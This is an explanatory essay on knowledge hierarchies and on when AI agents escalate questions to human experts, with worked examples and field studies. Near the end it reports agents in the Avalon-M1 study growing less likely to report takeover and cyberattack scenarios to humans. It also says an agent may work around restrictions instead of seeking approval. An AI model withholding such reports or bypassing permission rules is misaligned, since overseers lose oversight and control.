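The clearest evidence on questions comes from a government investigation and oversight agency in Colombia. The agency expected its cases to become more numerous and less routine, but it could afford to train only 63 of its 526 front-line workers, so it chose them by lottery. They received 120 hours of training between August and December 2018, mostly in legal analysis, writing and subjects specific to their jobs. Espinosa and Stanton (2022), in *Training, Communications Patterns, and Spillovers Inside Organizations*, compared April to June 2018 with the same months of 2019.

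An independent unit at the agency sets weekly goals for each employee and scores how well the employee meets them. Trained workers' average score rose from 71.9% to 78.5%, while untrained workers' average barely changed, from 72.6% to 72.1%.

Emails from trained workers to managers fell by 74%, or by 62% after allowing for a general decline in email between the two years.

The managers benefited too. They have their own tasks, such as planning investigations, and the agency does not judge them by their subordinates' results. Scores rose by about 5.5 percentage points among managers who had received the most emails from the workers who were later trained, and did not change among those who had received the fewest. Espinosa and Stanton cautiously attribute one percentage point of the average manager's improvement to the training.

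This experiment changed what workers knew, as a firm should do when the learning cost falls, but left the helping cost unchanged. It doesn't show how a firm would respond to a lower learning cost, because a fixed budget determined how many people the agency trained. The closest equivalent for a company with an AI agent would be to improve the agent's instructions and see whether it interrupts people less often.

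Emails are an imperfect count of questions because Espinosa and Stanton could see who wrote to whom but not what they wrote. In a survey of 90 front-line workers, three out of four gave asking for help as their main reason for contacting superiors. In a smaller survey in 2024, only 51% of emails contained requests for help or replies to them, and 30% were requests for authorization. If those shares also held in 2018, trained workers must have written less about other matters too, since emails fell by 62%.

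The results also help distinguish the model from theories in which managers exist to check that people work. The agency didn't change its staff numbers or formal structure, and 85% of the workers surveyed said supervision had stayed the same. If managers mainly watched for slacking, there would have been little reason for them to hear less from workers who had learned more law.

Espinosa and Stanton then fitted an extended version of the knowledge hierarchy to the data, with these results:

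- Front-line workers could settle only about 20% of their tasks alone before the training, and trained workers could settle about 70% afterwards.
- Each request took a manager about a tenth of the time a worker needs for a task.
- A worker lost about twice that much time getting the help, because managers had other requests to answer first.

On these figures, trained workers needed help with 30% of their tasks instead of about 80%. They also completed more tasks because they spent less time waiting, so the total number of requests fell by somewhat less, 58%, which is close to the drop in emails.

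In the same calculation, about 45% of the program's benefits came from the time it freed for managers. A company that measured only the trainees' own output would therefore miss almost half of the program's value. The exact share is uncertain because the calculation treats every shortfall in a manager's score as time spent helping, and managers can miss their goals for many other reasons.

The agency also departed from the best organization in Garicano's model in two ways. First, its managers both helped others and did work of their own, whereas in the model everyone does one or the other. Espinosa and Stanton suggest that queues may explain this, since a manager who only answered questions would keep workers waiting. Second, some trained workers began to help untrained colleagues, creating an informal, unplanned layer of solvers. This had little measurable effect on the untrained workers'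 scores but probably spared the managers some further questions.

### The cost of starting a conversation

In Garicano's model, a question burdens only the solver. An experiment at an American call center suggests that the burden on the asker can matter more. The center's salespeople sell television, phone and internet packages to callers. A computer assigns the calls at random, so everyone in a division has the same opportunities, yet a salesperson at the 75th percentile earns the company about 48% more per call than one at the 25th.

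Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, wanted to know why the weaker agents didn't learn from the stronger ones. Perhaps they were reluctant to ask, or perhaps the stronger agents had no reason to help. For four weeks in 2017, 653 agents each had a randomly chosen partner, under one of four conditions:

- Some pairs filled in worksheets about their difficult calls, asked each other for advice and wrote it down, with a free lunch as a reward.
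- Some competed for weekly prizes worth about $50 per person by raising their joint sales.
- Some did both.
- The rest had a partner and saw their joint results on a screen, with no further instructions or rewards.

Revenue per call rose 24% with the meetings and 13% with the prizes, compared with the agents who had only a partner. Adding prizes to the meetings made little difference. Twenty weeks after the experiment ended, agents who had taken part in meetings, with or without prizes, were still selling 18% to 21% more than the control groups, while the gain from prizes alone had disappeared. The published version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows* describes the average gain from the meetings more cautiously, as more than 15%.

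Weak sellers improved most when they met strong ones, which suggests that the worksheets did more than make agents think about their own calls. Between 72% and 82% of the worksheets recorded specific advice, such as how to present a bundle or what to do when a customer fails a credit check. Some agents wrote down only encouragement, such as "stay positive". The agents with specific advice on their worksheets had the largest lasting gains.

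The agents already knew who the best sellers were, so finding the right person was not the main obstacle. One agent described an "intimidation factor" that had kept her from approaching colleagues, and said the meetings gave her an excuse to talk to one of the best agents in the company. The experiment therefore made it easier to start a conversation but did not change the helping cost as the model defines it.

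Sandvik and colleagues measured sales and had the worksheets, which recorded some of the advice, but they did not count questions or measure how many problems agents solved alone. Still, the lasting gains are hard to reconcile with a model in which people learn nothing from answers. In that model, workers know less when asking becomes easier, whereas the call center agents came to know more, because an agent who had once heard how to handle a failed credit check could use the advice on every later call.

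The two results can both be true over different periods. The experiment lasted a few weeks, and the company did not cut training in response to agents asking each other for advice. The model describes what a firm would choose once it could rely on such help. The company later added a version of the meetings to its training for new staff, so it used easier access to advice to teach people more.

### Questions across a police control room

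The helper's time is visible in the Greater Manchester police. When someone calls the emergency number, a call handler questions the caller and writes up the incident on a computer. A radio operator then reads the entry and sends an officer. If the entry is unclear or too long, the operator may find it quicker to ask the handler than to work through it.

*Face-to-Face Communication in Organisations* (Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier, 2020) used the chance pairing of call handlers and operators to find out what happened when the two could talk in person. From November 2009 to January 2012, they worked in four rooms in different parts of the city. Each operator covered a fixed area, but calls went to whichever handler was free, so it was a matter of chance whether the two sat in the same room. They could always send each other electronic messages, wherever they sat.

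When the handler and operator were in the same room, officers reached the scene 2% sooner, and the response was faster still when the two desks were closer together. Sharing a room also meant that handlers spent 2.5% more time marked as "not ready" for the next call. In 2012, the police moved all the handlers to one site and the operators to two others, and response times for violent crimes rose by 8%, or about a minute for a typical incident.

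Here the operator had a shorter trip across the room to ask a question, and the exchange itself probably became quicker. Battiston and colleagues inferred conversations from the operator's speed and the handler's unavailability rather than observing them, so the study can't show how many questions operators asked or how long each one took. It does show that making it easier to ask can increase the total time helpers spend answering, which the exponential version of Garicano's model would not predict for a fall in the helping cost. One possible reason is that pairs in different rooms could not talk in person, so sharing a room allowed new conversations as well as shortening existing ones.

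The handler is also an unusual solver, with no more expertise than the operator, but has spoken to the caller. An operator asking the handler a question is more like a coding agent asking its user what they want than a junior lawyer asking a partner a question.

Solvers in the model always answer as well as they can, but the handlers seem to have weighed the operator's needs against their own. Their main task was to keep the queue of callers short, under a national target of answering 90% of calls within ten seconds. The signs of help were stronger when the operator was busy and weaker when the handler was busy. They were also stronger when the two were the same gender, were close in age or had worked together for longer.

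Handlers also appear to have helped less in the month of their performance review and more just after a pay upgrade, when they had less need for good figures of their own. Although operators' questions were no harder to answer in a review month, the time spent answering them counted against the handler's own record, while the benefit went to the operator and the person waiting for the police.

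## When the worker or the expert is a machine

In Garicano's 2000 model everyone starts out identical, so it makes no difference who becomes a worker and who becomes a solver. An AI agent brings its own knowledge to a firm, which may be more or less than a given employee has. A theory that places the agent in the hierarchy therefore has to let people differ in knowledge too.

### People who differ in skill

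In *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (2006), Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg give people different learning costs. Each unit of knowledge costs t − α for someone with skill α, where t is the same for everyone and falls when information becomes easier to look up. The least skilled become workers and the most skilled end up at the top. Pay rises faster than skill because solvers can use what they know on a whole team's problems.

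Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg show that two kinds of market, neither of which needs a manager, lead to the same pattern of questions as a firm. In a referral market, people sell the problems they could not solve. A problem sells for less if a highly skilled person has already failed at it, because the failure shows that it is hard. In a consulting market, whoever has the problem pays an expert for help, so the theory would also cover an AI agent that pays outside experts by the question.

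### Compute that works or advises

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to a simpler version of this economy. Each person has a fixed knowledge level z, the share of problems they can solve alone. Firms have at most two layers. AI agents run on compute (processing power) and all have the same knowledge level, zAI. One unit of compute does the work of one person with that knowledge.

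An autonomous AI, in their terms, can take on tasks as a worker or answer questions as a solver. A non-autonomous AI can only give advice. Five types of firm are then possible:

- one person working alone;
- one AI agent working alone;
- people who ask a more knowledgeable person;
- AI agents who ask a more knowledgeable person;
- people who ask an AI agent.

No firm uses AI agents in both layers, because the solver would know exactly what the workers know. If ten agents can each solve 60% of problems, they fail on four out of ten on average. An eleventh copy would fail on the same four, so the firm would pay for eleven agents and get the output of ten. A weak model could get help from a stronger one, but Ide and Talamàs find that the two would coexist only if the weak model needed much less compute.

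### Who gains from each kind of AI

Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more AI agents than people can work with, but also more tasks than people and agents together can take on. Some agents therefore work alone, and renting an autonomous agent costs what it would produce alone, which is zAI.

This makes it easy to work out what a person earns by answering agents' questions. The solver can answer 1/h questions in the time one task takes, where h is the helping cost. A person with knowledge s can solve a share (s − zAI)/(1 − zAI) of the problems that defeat the agents, and each solution is worth one unit of output. The solver's pay is therefore

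(1/h) × (s − zAI)/(1 − zAI).

Someone who can solve every problem earns 1/h, however good the AI is. Better AI agents ask for help less often, but the solver can then serve more of them, and so still spends all day answering questions.

In their figures, Ide and Talamàs set h at 0.5, spread people's knowledge evenly between 0 and 1, and compare a "basic" AI that knows what an ordinary worker knows (0.425) with an "advanced" one that knows what a solver knows (0.85). Solving their equations for these values gives the following results:

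| | Share of people who are solvers | Pay of someone who can solve nothing alone | Pay of someone who can solve 90% | Pay of someone who can solve everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24% | 0.36 | 1.14 | 1.58 |
| Basic, autonomous | 47% | 0.27 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| Basic, advice only | 19% | 0.43 | 1.09 | 1.56 |
| Advanced, autonomous | 15% | 0.43 | 1.03 | 2.00 |
| Advanced, advice only | 2% | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.24 |

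A basic autonomous AI doubles the number of human solvers, because the agents get stuck on more than half of their tasks and need people to help. The most knowledgeable people leave their human teams to answer the agents, so the remaining workers have to ask someone who knows less. The least knowledgeable worker's solver now knows 53% of the answers, down from 76%.

When the autonomous AI is advanced, that worker asks an AI agent for help and earns more than before. The agent can solve 85% of problems. The human solvers who lose are those who know slightly more or slightly less than the AI. Someone who can solve 90% of problems, for example, can solve only a third of those the AI can't.

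An AI that can only give advice creates no questions of its own. In this model it is also free to use, because there is more compute than people need for advice and the rest has no other use. People who ask it therefore keep everything they produce with its help. *Introducing AI Agents*, Balsinde's summary of a talk by Talamàs, explains that this help is worth most to people who often get stuck. An advanced adviser nearly eliminates human solvers, since only people who know more than it does have anything to add. Total output is still lower than with an autonomous AI, because some compute sits idle.

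The number of questions that reach people therefore depends heavily on whether the AI asks or answers them. The exact figures are less reliable than the contrast between the two cases. Ide and Talamàs put all knowledge on a single scale, so in their model an AI that knows more than a person also knows everything that person knows. This scale can't represent a coding agent that understands databases better than its user but doesn't know what the user's company already pays for.

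They also let a problem move up only once, which makes some workers skip the AI. A person who knows almost as much as the AI is better off asking another person, because the AI can rarely solve a problem that person can't. If problems could pass through any number of layers at no cost to the worker, everyone who knew less than the AI would ask it first.

### Scarce and abundant compute

Human solvers have a secure place in this economy only as long as there are more tasks than agents to do them. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, compares this situation with one in which compute is so abundant that agents run out of tasks and cost nothing to use. Combining his cases with the model gives these roles for people:

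| | Basic AI | Expert AI |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, compute scarce | AI displaces workers, and more people become solvers | Many people produce with AI advice, and the best solve what it can't |
| Autonomous, compute abundant | People who know no more than the AI have no work, and the others solve its exceptions | AI does most tasks, with almost nothing left for people to solve |
| Advice only | People produce and ask AI about harder problems | Everyone produces with AI, and few human solvers remain |

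Cheaper compute changes little in the bottom row, where AI only advises, because a person must still carry out the task. When AI is autonomous, cheaper compute removes the protection that people get from the price of agents. A firm that must pay for agents may still prefer a person with AI advice, but if agents are free and just as capable, it has no reason to hire a person. Garicano calls the case of free, autonomous expert AI "Full dystopia (or utopia?)".

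He also argues that the two cases with expert AI converge as long as compute is scarce, because even autonomous AI then mostly advises people. Workers' pay converges less, however. In Ide and Talamàs's example, the least knowledgeable worker earns 0.43 with an advanced autonomous AI and 0.85 with an equally capable AI adviser. The gap remains even when the AI can solve nearly everything, because a firm that uses an autonomous agent as an adviser gives up what the agent could have produced alone.

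The distinction between working and advising may explain two findings that seem to conflict. Garicano lists payroll and vacancy data showing that entry-level jobs exposed to AI have declined sharply since 2022, and many studies in which AI assistants helped the least experienced people most. Ide and Talamàs point out that the assistants in those studies gave advice, whereas firms that hire fewer juniors may be using AI as a worker. They call for research that estimates the two effects separately.

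### Answers that someone has to check

An AI agent in Ide and Talamàs's model either solves a problem or fails, and it never hands over a wrong solution. Xu and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model an AI sometimes gives a wrong answer that looks right, so the firm has someone check everything it produces. The effect on workers depends on where the firm uses the AI:

| Use of AI | Who checks | What workers need to know |
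|---|---|---|
| Does the easier tasks | Workers | More |
| Helps workers solve problems beyond their knowledge | Experts | Less |
| Answers workers' questions | Experts | Less |
| Helps experts reply faster | Experts | Less |

Suppose an expert's answer takes 0.8 of the time a task takes, and checking an AI's answer takes 0.3. At the wages Xu and colleagues use in their figures, the share of problems a worker should learn to solve is 0.8125 times the expert time that one more question would take. Before the firm adopts AI, that time is 0.8, so the share is 0.8125 × 0.8 = 65%.

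Now the firm lets an AI answer workers' questions first, and 20% of its answers are wrong. A question that the AI can handle takes an average of 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.46 of expert time, so the best level of worker knowledge drops to 0.8125 × 0.46, or 37%. The table shows what happens as the AI becomes able to answer harder questions:

| Hardest problems AI can answer | Workers solve alone | AI answers | Experts answer | Expert time per task |
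|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | – | 35% | 0.28 |
| Up to 60% of the difficulty range | 37% | 23% | 40% | 0.42 |
| Up to 80% | 37% | 43% | 20% | 0.36 |
| Up to 95% | 37% | 58% | 5% | 0.31 |

The experts are busier than before in every case, even though the AI answers many of the questions. Easier access to help again leads the firm to hire workers who know less and ask more, and experts also have to check the AI's replies. Experts would still spend 0.29 on each task even if the AI could answer everything. An AI that covered 95% of the range and got only 5% of its answers wrong would reduce this to 0.27, just below the starting point.

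Workers' autonomy stays at 37% however capable the AI becomes. Hiring depends on the cost of one more question near the limit of the worker's knowledge, and the AI can already answer those questions. A more capable AI takes over harder questions without changing that cost. If the AI becomes more reliable, the cost falls and the firm hires people who know less.

When the AI does the easier tasks itself, workers become more autonomous instead. Suppose it takes on the easiest 40% of tasks and again gets 20% of them wrong. Workers spend 0.5 of a task's time checking each result and another 0.8 correcting each error, so the firm needs only 0.864 of a worker per task. Because it pays fewer workers for their knowledge, it can afford workers who know more. The best level of worker knowledge therefore rises from 65% to 75%, and fewer questions reach the experts.

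All these results hold only if the firm checks every AI output. In the software company where AI tripled the number of pull requests, almost a third of them eventually received no human review. A firm that skips checks saves expert time but accepts some errors, and the model doesn't cover how many it should accept.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known field study of an AI adviser, followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

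Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant helped most with relatively rare problems, which a knowledge hierarchy would leave to solvers. Customers also became less likely to ask for a manager, as one would expect if the assistant took over part of the managers' role. But these requests came from customers, not staff, so they don't measure how often staff needed help. Customers were also more polite when staff had the assistant, and some may have stopped asking for a manager because the conversation was more pleasant.

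### Teaching one agent teaches all of them

Firms in the 2000 model reserve rare knowledge for solvers because they have fewer solvers than workers to train. This reason no longer applies when training one agent trains them all. Ide and Talamàs point out that an AI can learn tacit knowledge from examples, and that a firm can then use that knowledge on all its compute at once instead of on one problem at a time.

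The invoice agent described earlier shows how much this matters. The company handled 1,000 invoices a week, and a unit of knowledge cost $4 per invoice, or $4,000 a week in total. If copies of the agent can share that knowledge, the total stays the same when the company handles more invoices. With questions of six minutes and an accountant who costs $100 an hour, the earlier formula for the best escalation share gives:

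| Invoices per week | Learning cost per invoice | Escalation share | Questions per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4.00 | 10% | 100 |
| 10,000 | $0.40 | 1% | 100 |
| 100,000 | $0.04 | 0.1% | 100 |

The accountant gets 100 questions a week no matter how many invoices arrive. Higher volume makes it worthwhile to teach the agents about rarer problems, and if problems are exponentially distributed, the resulting drop in the share of invoices they escalate exactly offsets the growth in volume. If the company instead had to train a new clerk for every 1,000 invoices, the learning cost per invoice would stay at $4, and 100,000 invoices would produce 10,000 questions.

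The result depends on the extra invoices raising the same mix of problems. If they come from new countries with different tax rules, the agents have more to learn. Copying also takes some computation, since an agent that works from written instructions has to process them again for every task. But the learning cost per task can still become very small for knowledge that applies everywhere.

Knowledge that applies to only one customer is reused less often. A million copies of a coding agent can all use what its developer taught them about databases, but the fact that one user's company already pays for a particular database is useful only on that company's projects. The effort of finding this out is spread over a few tasks instead of millions. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining questions should therefore be about local facts like this one.

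### When a question is worth asking once

Unlike a worker in the 2000 model, an agent can store an answer and resolve the same question alone next time. Asking for help more often at first can therefore make it more autonomous later.

Suppose a supplier's invoices don't show whether the price includes tax. The agent is 95% sure it does. A wrong payment costs $100, and asking the accountant costs $10. For a single invoice the agent should guess, because the expected loss is $5. But if the supplier sends an invoice every month, guessing for a year has an expected cost of 12 × $5 = $60, compared with $10 for asking once and remembering the answer. The two options cost the same at two invoices, and asking is cheaper from the third on.

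For a question that will come up n times, the earlier confidence threshold for asking becomes

1 − (cost of asking / (n × cost of an error)).

| Times the question will come up | Ask if less sure than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 5 | 98% |
| 20 | 99.5% |

An agent with a memory should therefore ask about some things that an agent without one would guess. The number of questions may rise when a company first adds a memory, then fall as the stored answers accumulate. A count taken in the first week could make a useful memory seem unhelpful.

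Several conditions can weaken the case for asking:

- The answer may go out of date. If the supplier changes its practice so often that an answer is good for only two invoices on average, asking just breaks even.
- The company may notice a wrong payment at once and correct the agent. A guess then risks only one error, with an expected cost of $5, and is cheaper than asking however often the question returns.
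- The accountant may be wrong. If this happens 1% of the time, repeating the answer on twelve invoices adds $12 to the expected cost. Asking is still worthwhile at a total of $22, but a single mistake now affects every invoice.

Whether a copied agent should ask for help depends partly on whether the copies share a memory. If twelve agents each handle one of the supplier's invoices and share a memory, the first should ask, because the others can use the answer. Without a shared memory, each agent faces the question only once and should guess, and if the guess is wrong, all twelve make the same error.

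### A hierarchy among copies

A team of identical agents has developed something like middle management, although identical agents have no reason to consult each other in Ide and Talamàs's model. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to run small organizations. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, who talk through a message board and share files. All the agents use the same model weights and receive the same reward, based on what the whole organization achieves before a deadline.

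At first, all the specialists typically reported directly to the chief executive. In 15 environments where the organizations built software, "lead" roles such as Lead Engineer made up about 1% of hires early in training and 11% by the end. Specialists read the lead's work log 15 times as often as another colleague's, and sent the lead 3.3 times as many messages. The chief executive read the lead's log 25 times as often as those of other specialists.

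These agents can help one another because they have different contexts. The lead usually wrote the first version of the program, so it has information about the code that the others lack, even though they all have the same weights. A copy is useless as a solver only if it also has the same context.

However, the lead is not a solver in Garicano's sense, because nobody in his model both produces and helps. The lead made twice as many production tool calls as other specialists and spent only 6.5% of its calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. Helping takes the lead almost no time because the others mostly read its log, so it can keep working.

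The hierarchy seems to reduce communication more than it reduces learning. Coordination took 12% of working time in organizations with one specialist and 30% in those with eight. If every agent had to keep in touch with every other, the share would rise from 12% to 96% with eight specialists. If all communication ran through a tree of reporting lines, it would rise to 21%, which is much closer to the measured 30%.

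These organizations mainly gained speed. A single agent that could use as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) achieved about four-fifths of the improvement but took roughly three times as long. The hierarchy was also partly designed, since Zarov and colleagues built in the chief executive and the power to hire, and training added only the leads.

It also changed how often the agents turned to people outside the organization. Zarov and colleagues tested them in three scenarios: a takeover, a cyberattack and a falsified safety report. The agents almost always refused to take part in the harm, but in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios they became less likely to report it to humans as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect this is because nothing in training rewarded such reports, though they did not test that. If that is right, agents can learn to consult one another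 more and tell people less, even when contacting a person is no harder than before.

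## What counts as an exception: ignorance, stakes, preferences and permission

In Garicano's model, a problem is an exception only if the worker doesn't know how to solve it. The invoice agent from the earlier examples could have four different reasons to go to the accountant:

- A fraudster has changed a supplier's bank details, and the agent takes the new ones for a routine update.
- The agent is 93% sure that an invoice is genuine, but a wrong payment would be expensive.
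- A supplier offers a discount for early payment, and the agent doesn't know whether the company would rather keep the cash.
- The agent knows what to pay, but company rules require the accountant's approval.

A lower helping cost should lead to more questions in some of these cases but not in all.

### Problems that the agent doesn't notice

A mechanic whose machine still won't start knows that the repair has failed, but an agent that pays a fraudster gets no such signal, because the payment goes through like any other. Making it easier to ask questions doesn't help, because the agent sees no reason to ask one.

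Suppose that 10% of the company's 1,000 weekly invoices raise problems beyond the agent's knowledge, and that it recognizes 60% of these problems. It asks the accountant about 60 invoices and gets the other 40 wrong. If the accountant takes three minutes to answer each question instead of six, the accountant saves three hours a week, but the 40 errors remain.

Cheaper questions can even increase errors, because a company that follows the theory will then teach the agent less. If the agent then lacks the knowledge to handle 20% of invoices, it asks 120 questions and makes 80 errors.

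A company that took these errors into account would teach the agent much more to begin with. Bloom and colleagues' model can include them with one change. Let r be the share of unknown problems that the agent recognizes, L the cost of an error, and hW the cost of the accountant's time per question. Each problem that the agent hasn't learned then costs

r·hW + (1 − r)·L

on average, where the original model has only hW. With r = 0.6, six-minute questions at $100 an hour and $100 per error, this is $6 + $40 = $46. With the earlier values for learning cost and predictability (c = $4 and λ = 4), the best outcomes are:

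| Unknown problems the agent recognizes | Time per question | Invoices beyond its knowledge | Questions per week | Unnoticed errors per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 minutes | 10% | 100 | 0 |
| All | 3 minutes | 20% | 200 | 0 |
| 60% | 6 minutes | 2.2% | 13 | 9 |
| 60% | 3 minutes | 2.3% | 14 | 9 |

When the agent recognizes every gap in its knowledge, halving the time per question doubles the optimal number of questions. When it misses 40% of the gaps, halving the time hardly changes that number, because most of the harm from ignorance then comes from errors, and faster answers don't make those errors less harmful.

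Sometimes another observer can notice what the agent missed. Garicano and Prat describe an older account of management by exception, from the team theory of Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner. Team members work independently until one sees an emergency signal, and then they all share what they know in a meeting, which has a fixed cost. The team decides in advance which signals justify a meeting. If that cost falls, more signals will justify one, but someone still has to see the signal. Two independent observers who each miss 40% of problems will both miss only 16%, but two copies of the same model with the same information would tend to miss the same ones.

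### When an error costs more than a question

Every solved problem is worth one unit of output in Garicano's model, and a failure costs no more than the lost unit. Real errors can cost almost nothing or ruin a company. Let p be the agent's chance of being right, L the loss from an error, and K the full cost of asking. If the human is always right, the threshold from *Act or Escalate?* applies with K in place of the human's labor, and the agent should ask when

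(1 − p)L > K,

that is, when p is below 1 − K/L. This gives the following results:

| Loss from an error | Ask if less sure than, at K = $5 | Ask if less sure than, at K = $2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 95% | 97.5% |
| $20 | 75% | 87.5% |
| $4 | Never ask | 37.5% |

When asking costs half as much, the agent should tolerate only half the risk of error. How many questions this adds depends on how confident the agent usually is. If its confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the share of tasks it asks about might rise from 90% to 95% when $100 is at stake, and from 50% to 75% when $20 is at stake. In this example, most of the new questions are about the lower-stakes tasks.

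High stakes can also turn a common task into an exception. Suppose an agent makes the same kind of payment every day and gets it right 99% of the time. Garicano's ordering would leave such a frequent task to the worker. But if an error costs $50,000, the expected loss is $500 a day, so it is well worth spending $5 to ask first.

The human may be wrong too. If the human is right with probability q, asking is worthwhile when (q − p)L > K, so the agent should ask when p is below q − K/L. With an accountant who is right 97% of the time, the agent should ask about a possible $100 error when it is less than 92% sure, instead of the 95% that would apply if the accountant were always right.

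### Deciding to escalate halfway through

An agent may learn more about its chances as it works. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small "junior" model that writes an answer step by step and can hand the task to a stronger "senior" model at any point. The solver is another model here, but the junior faces the same decision as an agent that could ask a human. The aim is to minimize the expected value of

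κ × (number of steps taken) + γ (if the junior escalates) + L (if the final answer is wrong),

where κ is the cost of one step and γ is the cost of escalating, including the delay.

After each step, the system updates its estimate that the junior will succeed. The evidence can be how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next words. Suppose the junior succeeds on 60% of tasks, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If a pattern then appears that is four times as common in failures as in successes, the odds fall to 0.375 to 1, or a 27% chance of success.

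A simple rule compares escalating now with finishing the task alone. It escalates when the estimated chance of success is below

q − γ/L + (remaining steps × κ)/L.

At the last step, the third term disappears and the rule becomes the threshold for a fallible solver, where γ is the penalty for asking.

The simple rule leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. Shaikh simulated 40-step answers in which the senior was right 90% of the time, with a penalty of 1 for an error, 0.15 for escalating and 0.002 for each step. The rule's threshold starts at 83%, but the junior succeeds on only 60% of tasks, so the rule escalated 62% of tasks at the first step. Waiting one more step adds a penalty of only 0.002 and may show that escalating is unnecessary, which avoids the penalty of 0.15.

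The best policy takes this into account by working backwards from the last step. At each step, it compares the cost of escalating with the expected cost of continuing and choosing well later. In the simulation, its threshold rose only from 2% to 8% during most of the answer, then jumped to 75% at the end, when no more evidence could arrive. Counting each error as 1, the results were:

| Policy | Correct answers | Tasks escalated | Total cost per task |
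|---|---|---|---|
| Junior only | 60.1% | 0% | 0.479 |
| Senior only | 90.1% | 100% | 0.249 |
| Simple rule | 93.4% | 68% | 0.195 |
| Best policy | 96.0% | 40% | 0.151 |

The two models together outperform the senior because the simulation makes the senior equally reliable on easy and hard tasks. Shaikh warns against giving this advantage any weight.

One test gave 257 short programming tasks to two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The smaller model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%, but the larger one solved only 54 (56%) of the 97 tasks that the smaller one had failed. A threshold set as if the larger model were 81% reliable on every task would therefore overstate the value of its help on the hardest ones.

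The test used a constant threshold instead of the best policy. With the threshold at 50%, the junior escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and 74.7% of final answers were correct. The two models together generated 2% fewer tokens than the junior working alone, because the junior abandoned many failing answers early. Letting the junior finish every answer before deciding whether to escalate took 41% more tokens than the junior alone, for about the same accuracy. These figures count all tokens equally, although the larger model's tokens cost more to produce.

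Early escalation saves work but relies on weak evidence. At the start of an answer, the estimate ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing. By the end, it did so 76% of the time.

### The cost of misjudged confidence

Shaikh proves a limit on how much a poor estimate can cost. If the junior uses the simple rule's threshold, the extra cost per task is at most

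L × average gap between the estimated and the true chance of success.

With $100 at stake, an average gap of three percentage points could cost up to $3 per task, more than half the price of a $5 question.

The estimates also have to distinguish between tasks. If a model estimated a 62.3% chance of success on every programming task, it would be right on average, but its estimates could not be used to choose which tasks to escalate. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. It penalizes estimates that are wrong on average or that fail to separate good answers from bad ones.

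In another simulation, Shaikh made some of the junior's failures look like successes. When this affected 30% of failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks escalated fell from 47% to 37%. Anyone who judged the junior by how rarely it needed help would have thought it had improved.

Cheaper questions do little to prevent such confident errors. An agent that is wrong but 99% sure will ask about a possible $100 loss only if a question costs less than $1. At that price, it will also ask about every other $100 decision of which it is even slightly less sure. Shaikh suggests comparing the junior's answers with those of other models, which may disagree even when the junior is confident.

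### What only the user can say

An agent can't learn what a particular user likes just by becoming more capable. Suppose an agent books flights, and 70% of travelers would choose the earlier of two departures. If nothing the agent can look up shows which kind of traveler this one is, even a very capable agent has at best a 70% chance of choosing correctly. If the wrong flight would bother the traveler as much as losing $10, choosing the earlier one without asking has an expected cost of $3. The agent should therefore guess when a question costs $5 and ask when it costs $2.50, so agents should ask about preferences more often as asking gets cheaper.

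Teaching is different, though, because a firm can send a mechanic on a course without taking up the senior mechanic's time, but only the user can teach an agent the user's preferences. The agent's learning cost and helping cost therefore both consist largely of the user's time, and when one falls, the other will tend to fall too.

If a better interface halves the time needed for both answering and teaching, the number of questions stays the same, as it did for the invoice agent when both became quicker. The user spends half as much time on them.

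A defender of the theory could say that preferences are knowledge the user has and the agent lacks. The agent can learn the common ones, ask about the rare ones and remember the answers. The user then resembles Garicano's solver, with expertise in one subject, their own preferences.

This describes settled preferences well. A traveler who always wants an aisle seat needs to say so only once, and the agent should learn this before it learns what the traveler wants to eat on overnight flights. Management by exception applies, and an agent with better memory should ask fewer questions.

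The theory works less well when the user hasn't made up their mind. If nobody at the company has decided whether to take early-payment discounts, for example, the agent has no answer to learn. When it asks, the accountant has to look at the cash forecast and decide. The theory can treat this as a high helping cost, which the agent could reduce by preparing the forecast. But next month's forecast may call for a different decision, so remembering the answer may save little time.

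An agent also doesn't always learn of its mistakes. An incorrect invoice may show up in the accounts, but a traveler on the wrong flight may never mention it. The agent then can't find out that it overestimated its own accuracy. Asking a question therefore has some value even when the agent is fairly confident, because the answer shows how well it has been guessing.

The defense fails when people want to make the choice themselves. An agent might correctly predict the name a couple would give their child, but the couple would still want to choose it. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) cites experiments that measure how much people value control beyond what it earns them. An agent can learn that a couple wants to decide, and it then has a reason to ask them even if it knows the likely answer.

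### Who has the right to decide

If the company requires approval for payments above $10,000, the agent needs that approval even when it knows the right amount and the accountant has no better answer. The stakes rule misses this case. When the agent is certain, p = 1 and (1 − p)L is zero, so under that rule it should never ask.

An agent therefore shouldn't skip an approval because the accountant is busy that day. The time approvals take does matter to whoever writes the rules. If it is too much, the company can raise the limit to $20,000, and the agent will then ask less often because its instructions have changed.

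Making it easier to ask questions also doesn't ensure that an agent will respect the rules. An agent that treats a restriction as another technical problem to solve may work around it instead of asking for permission.

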